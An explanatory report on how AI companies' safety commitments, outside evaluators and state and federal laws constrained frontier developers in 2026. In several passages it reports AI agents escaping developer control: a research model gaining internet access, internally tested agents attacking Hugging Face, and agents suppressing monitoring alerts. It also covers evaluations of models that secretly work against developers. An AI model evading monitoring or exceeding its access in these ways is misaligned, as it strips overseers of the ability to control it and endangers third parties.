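Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI policy organisation GovAI, at first disliked the new policy but later accepted most of it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not honour. They also valued the risk reports, which cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use. They still worried that rivals would copy the weaker promises without the reports, and that Anthropic would mostly be assessing its own work.

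The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a short and much harsher statement on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It ended by calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of undercutting its own safety pledges and racing to build AI that improves itself, while warning that such AI could escape human control. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, they included two Nobel laureates and people who want AI to advance faster as well as people who want it to slow down. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

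Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment from The National, which published *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). In its published reasons for the February change, Anthropic partly answers the petitioners' charge by explaining why it thinks pausing on its own would make the world less safe.

The statement is right that Anthropic weakened an important promise. It does not show that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors, because it reports no tests of any company's models and some signatories helped found rival companies. Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026) also describes the statement as a criticism of the company's conduct, not a technical assessment.

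### OpenAI stops work by choice

Anthropic had a rule about pausing but never had to use it, while OpenAI's leaders paused voluntarily. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would suspend some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. On 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and it resumed on 1 October.

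OpenAI described its new precautions that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. A model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before release.

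The pauses probably put OpenAI at a disadvantage, since its rivals could keep working, so they are better evidence that its leaders are willing to stop than a promise those leaders never had to keep. But the same leaders decided when to resume, and they might decide differently if a competitor were about to release a stronger model. The reviews will limit them only if somebody who does not answer to them can reject a safety case. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee could do this, because it already has the power to stop a release.

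### Microsoft's draft and Google's weapons pledge

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models in September 2026. Under the draft, models must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Hall's objection to Anthropic's constitution for Claude can also be made against Microsoft's code, since the company's leaders can rewrite it.

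In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a military drone project, Google published principles that included a promise not to develop AI for weapons. Later that year it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles. In February 2025 it removed the promise, citing global competition and arguing that democracies should lead in AI.

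The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, like Google, gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026.

### What the scores measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent for a version that predates the 2026 rewrite, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A policy that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could improve a good deal by adopting measures already in use elsewhere in the group.

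The companies' weakest areas included oversight by people who might object to their decisions. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero for internal audit. Most policies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their promises without clearly explaining why.

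These scores measure written promises, so a company could score well and ignore its policy, or score badly because it never wrote down the careful tests it runs. Members of the same organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the standard they applied. A low score is still informative, because outsiders cannot check whether a company has kept a vague promise.

The Future of Life Institute also grades companies on their wider conduct. In July 2026 it gave failing grades to xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral. Max Tegmark, one of the institute's founders, later signed the statement against Anthropic.

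In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on how well they had kept eight voluntary commitments to the White House, using only what each company had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have good security that they prefer not to describe, so these scores probably understate how many kept that commitment.

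### Cheap rules and costly ones

A record of compliance is weak evidence unless the company had to give something up to keep the rule. Anthropic's promise to pause stood for more than two years, but no model required a pause during that time, and the company removed the promise before keeping it meant giving anything up.

| Rule | What the company did | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Kept it from 2023, then dropped it before it applied | None so far |
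| Anthropic's level 3 safeguards | Narrowed the security standard, then put the safeguards in place | Moderate |
| Anthropic's remaining limits on military use | Refused to remove them | A legal battle with the White House |
| Google's promise not to develop weapons | Kept it for almost seven years, then dropped it | Possibly a very large contract |

Anthropic's dispute over military use is the clearest case of a company keeping a rule to its own disadvantage. The National reported in November 2026 that the company was still in a legal battle with the White House, which had demanded that it lift some restrictions on the defence department's use of its models. Anthropic could have avoided the fight by rewriting its terms. Its refusal makes it harder to argue that the company abandons any rule that becomes inconvenient.

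### Can a rule bind if its author can revise it?

Karnofsky argues that people should judge each revision on its merits. A company that cannot change its policy may have to spend years meeting a requirement that turns out to do little for safety. Employees may then follow the wording and ignore the purpose, or come to resent safety work in general. He also says a voluntary pause was never a main goal of these policies. He wanted them to embarrass companies into working faster on safeguards, which does not require an unbreakable promise.

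A company should be able to change its safety tests if it discovers that they cannot show whether a risk is high or low. Anthropic adopted level 3 safeguards because it could not show that the risk of its model helping novices make weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

New knowledge does less to explain why Anthropic changed its promise to pause. Anthropic knew in 2023 that rivals might not follow, and its policy addressed that possibility. Karnofsky himself says that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. Anthropic did learn that people who would suffer from a positive test result felt pressure to find a negative one. It could have given the decision to someone outside the company, who would not have felt the same pressure. Instead it removed most of the consequences of a positive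 result. This probably makes the risk reports more honest, but it also means that a report of serious danger need not lead to a pause.

Anthropic also needs less consent to change its rules than some other companies do. Meta cannot change its Oversight Board's charter on its own, and OpenAI cannot end its agreement with California on its own. Anthropic's directors must consult the trust before rewriting the safety policy, but they don't need its consent. Requiring that consent would put an amendment lock on the policy and still allow sensible changes, since the trustees could approve a better test as easily as the directors can.

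The policy requires Anthropic to publish each new version and record what changed, but not to give reasons. Anthropic usually gives them anyway, but Williams and Freund found no explanation for why the February version left out nuclear and radiological weapons. In the 2025 version, Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect, but the 2026 version allows it to publish them on the same day, as it did in February.

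A waiting period would address the most suspicious kind of revision, one made just before a rule applies. If changes took effect only after 90 days, Anthropic could still have narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, but the models it launched later that month would have had to meet the old standard.

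## Outside evaluators and laws that AI companies helped to shape

A company that writes its own safety rules can invite outsiders to check whether it follows them, or ask legislators to turn them into law. AI companies did both in 2026. How far this restrains them depends on what the outsiders can do. Some can only see what happens inside the company, and others can also publish what they see. Stronger ones can delay or stop a decision, and a government can punish the company afterwards.

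### METR at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor with continuing access inside an AI company. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to bring embedded evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Outside evaluators had worked with these companies before, under tighter restrictions. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public information. That summer, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to study how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but only a broad summary was made public. OpenAI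 could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had cut.

Anthropic announced much better terms on 15 October. Six METR employees now have desks, company laptops and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or, in general, the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

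METR seems to have gained some of this by bargaining. Reuters reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers published, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

Anthropic bars its evaluators from owning shares in the company or depending on it for money, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team is doing.

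Anthropic has created three levels of access for outside evaluators, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has the lowest and needs the company's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners mostly keep their findings confidential, but they have a legal right to be there, and their agency can order the bank to stop a dangerous practice. METR can tell the public what it finds, but it has no legal right to be inside an AI company and cannot order one to stop anything.

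### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The first three test AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Goodfire studies how models work internally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its promises under a White House accord on superintelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as the other companies that agreed to independent evaluations.

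| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data or legal advice, and usually no model designs | Narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Agreed models and periods, and staff whom OpenAI authorises | Redactions, and extra conditions on what staff reveal |
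| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | Records and saved versions of the model from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Selected models, tests and records | Redactions, and no results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI has not defined | Publishes lessons as it goes, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

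The most detailed terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can turn down requests for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each cut affects its conclusions, which is an improvement on the summer, when the evaluators could not say what was missing.

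Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's than an inspector's. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

None of the four evaluators can delay a release or stop a training run. OpenAI can briefly delay publication of their reports so that it has time to fix the problems they describe. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this delay among the principles that OpenAI proposed for such work in September. A short delay is reasonable when a report describes a security hole that attackers could use.

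### What redactions hide, and what scope hides

The companies kept the power to make redactions and limit the scope of evaluations when they let outsiders in. Redactions are less worrying, at least under the newer terms, because readers know that something is missing. When scope is limited, an evaluator's report can be accurate but miss the main problem. METR will examine one training run at OpenAI, so a failure in another run would not appear in its report, and the report would not look incomplete. OpenAI acknowledged that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

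Transluce's agreement has a similar gap. Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish the results. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came from internal testing, so the restriction applies to the kind of model that has done the most damage so far.

OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo can speak to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what an employee reveals unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. It also has no access to the company's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

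Employees may be wary of talking anyway. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on its Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly. All three have criticised the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. They may have their own reasons to criticise OpenAI, but Transluce's description of its access supports their criticism of the terms.

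OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It has a legitimate interest in secrecy, because an evaluator may later work for a rival. But the limits that protect its secrets could also hide a serious failure, and OpenAI sets most of them. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's view that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that this might prevent a definite answer about whether OpenAI's models act against users.

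Even full access might not be enough. Three outside researchers had only six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face incident. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

The most promising part of Transluce's agreement is that its full, unredacted findings go to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. Transluce can also bring the committee disputes over access. Transluce may find problems that the committee might otherwise not hear about in time, and the committee can stop a release, which Transluce cannot do. Together they could be a real check if the committee is willing to act on the findings.

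OpenAI can end the arrangement without breaking any promise to Transluce or Apollo, because the two pilots last six weeks and four months and it can decline to renew them. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a longer assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. At Anthropic, Amodei promised permanent access, but no law requires the company to keep METR's team if a future chief executive finds it inconvenient. Only legislation can turn a company's promise of access into a duty.

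### California's second attempt

California's legislature first tried to regulate how companies build advanced AI, then settled for requiring them to disclose what they do. In 2024 it passed SB 1047, which would have required companies to undergo annual outside audits, be able to shut their models down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes.

Anthropic asked for changes while the bill was in the legislature. Legislators dropped a proposed state agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI still opposed it and argued that Congress should set such rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He asked a group of experts to recommend an alternative, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps*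 (2025).

The result was SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. A version from that July would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. In August, OpenAI urged Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or an agreement with the federal government. OpenAI got a small part of what it asked for, since the state may accept equivalent federal rules for reporting incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it.

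The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, and send the state government summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious risks. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

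California's SB 53 therefore gives legal force to rules that each company writes for itself. A developer can change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. But Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with the law and describes its better-known *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary, so the state may not be able to punish a breach of that policy.

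In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if such a model could also act independently for long periods. Like Regina, OpenAI was interpreting a rule it had written, but a Californian judge could in principle overrule it. No penalty under the law appears to have become public by early December 2026.

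### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after the bill's sponsors agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The law keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It takes effect in January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet.

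OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the rewritten act. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, a political fund whose first target was Alex Bores, one of the act's two sponsors. The fund says it wants one national law instead of many state ones, as does OpenAI. But other legislators could see that they might also be targeted if they sponsored a similar bill.

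Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation that Anthropic supported. OpenAI says all three laws have requirements in common. That spring, Wired reported that OpenAI was also backing another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability for some catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed that bill. By June, OpenAI was arguing against "blanket safe harbors from responsibility".

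In California and New York, legislators removed the provisions most burdensome to developers, and the remaining requirements were close to what the larger companies already did. The laws are still worth having, because a company that stops publishing its safety framework now breaks the law. But neither law allows the state to stop a release, and a $1 million penalty is tiny for companies of this size.

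### California sues under older laws

When California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta relied mainly on much older laws. He alleged unfair competition, based partly on OpenAI's statements about safety, and argued that its testing was a public nuisance. He called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

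Bonta brought neither claim directly under SB 53, though an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another law. One possible reason is that SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face physically hurt nobody. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

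IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants each defendant, including OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, to pay $2,500 per violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe only $200,000, though courts can count violations in ways that produce much larger totals. A court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models or give up profits would matter far more.

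OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Bonta relied partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he cited the company's admission in October that agents inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Publication can therefore lead to punishment even when the person publishing has no power to punish. That risk also gives a company's lawyers a reason to resist the next disclosure, so it is more important to have duties to report and protection for employees who know what happened.

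The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents, test a model and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw it from the European market. Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion would risk a fine of up to $1.5 billion. Companies helped to shape the code of practice that explains how to comply with the act. Meta refused to sign the code, but the act still applies to it. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models only in August 2026, so it has little record of using them yet.

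### What Amodei and OpenAI want from Congress

Amodei argued in June 2026 that transparency was no longer enough. He wanted the United States to treat the most powerful models as it treats aircraft, which need approval before they carry passengers. A qualified outside body would test each model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release only if one of these dangers posed an unacceptable risk, with protection against political favouritism.

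Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) went further, proposing that the government also be able to block risky training and that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

OpenAI had published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June. The plan would require a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not "approve or block deployments". If it lacked the staff or equipment to finish in time, the developer could release the model without penalty. Large developers would also need an annual outside audit, which neither California nor New York requires.

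OpenAI argues that CAISI needs experts, money and credibility before it takes on larger duties. That is a good reason not to give it a veto from the start. But OpenAI's plan would leave every release decision with the developer, even though OpenAI also writes that governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the safeguards. The time limit is also a problem, because a government that wanted weak oversight could keep CAISI short of staff.

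OpenAI also wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. A single set of rules would be easier to follow, but California could not pass a stricter law if the federal one proved too weak. The federal law might therefore last longer than some of its supporters want.

The table compares what each outside body could do. For the European Union, the two states and the proposals, it shows powers on paper.

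| Outside body | See | Publish | Delay or stop | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Almost everything about risk | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI's four assessors | What OpenAI agrees to show | Yes, with more limits | No | No |
| California and New York | Reports that companies must send | Summaries | No | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
| European Commission | Documents and the model itself | Yes | Yes | Up to 3 per cent of revenue |
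| CAISI, under OpenAI's plan | The model before release | The developer publishes the findings | No | For failing to comply with duties, not for ignoring advice |
| US government, under Amodei's plans | Test results and incidents | Not the main purpose | Yes, including some training | Not the main purpose |

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this charge against Amodei's November plan.

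Large companies may support expensive rules because small rivals cannot afford them. The state laws are weak evidence for this, because they exempt companies with less revenue and require little that the large developers did not already do. Amodei's plans would cost companies more. They would also be harder on companies that let anyone download their models, because a regulator cannot withdraw a model once thousands of people have copies. Anthropic does not release its main models this way, so it has a commercial interest in such rules even if Amodei's concern about safety is sincere. The company has said it will spend substantial money supporting its June proposals.

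The other kind of capture makes rules weak, and there is better evidence for it. Companies lobbied while California dropped its audits and New York dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases. Newsom and Hochul also worried about driving investment away, so lobbying was not the only cause. OpenAI's federal plan would give CAISI no power to stop a release. Sacks's criticism does not address weak rules, and a legislature that took only his advice would probably end up with even weaker ones.

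Amodei replies that no company can slow down safely by itself. Suppose, for example, that Anthropic finishes each new model 120 days before its nearest rival and uses it to build the next one (the numbers here are invented). If Anthropic alone waits 75 days before using a new model to build the next, its lead falls to 45 days. If it waits again with the next model, it is 30 days behind. If the law makes both companies wait 75 days, Anthropic keeps its 120-day lead, and outsiders have 75 days to examine each model.

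So a leading company could sensibly oppose waiting alone and support a law that makes everyone wait. Such a law would delay Anthropic first and leave its rivals no further behind, so it would not be capture in any useful sense. It could still go wrong, because somebody has to decide when a model is "much stronger" than the last, and a company that helped to write the definition might find a way round it. Chinese developers would also be free to ignore an American law, and Amodei thinks the need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down.

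Legislators can learn more by asking what a rule would make its supporters do. A company that asks for a rule it already follows gives up little. Amodei has asked for a power that could stop Anthropic from training a model, which would be a considerable concession if Congress passed it in that form. He is unlikely to get it soon, so he gives up little for now by asking.

### Two models withdrawn by order

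The US government showed in June 2026 that it could block an AI company's models without a new law. An executive order that month set up a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

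On the scale from seeing to punishing, this was much stronger than anything the evaluators or the states can do. Anthropic had not agreed to it, could not lift it alone, and lost the use of its best products. It easily passes the first two tests of a limit. It is harder to say whether it was lawful and whether it will last.

Congress has given the Commerce Department wide discretion over technology that could threaten national security. But export controls traditionally cover sending goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners, and officials have usually treated online access to software as a service, not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted whether existing law was clear enough. A court might still defer to the government on national security.

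Getting a court to decide would be difficult. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company could still argue that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the constitution. But a case could easily take longer than nineteen days, and a company that will need the department's cooperation for its next model has a strong reason not to sue.

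Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the administration over military use of its models. This does not prove that the June order was retaliation, and officials may have had good reasons based on the models' abilities. But the dispute shows why Amodei wanted any power to block a model to come with protection against favouritism. A government that can withdraw a product without publishing its reasons can use that power against a dangerous model or an uncooperative company, and outsiders would have trouble telling which had happened.

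The government can sometimes limit a model's release without issuing an order. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, so there was no order for a court to review. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about how its AI testing framework worked, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The framework rests on an executive order, so a later president could abandon it or apply it more harshly without asking Congress.
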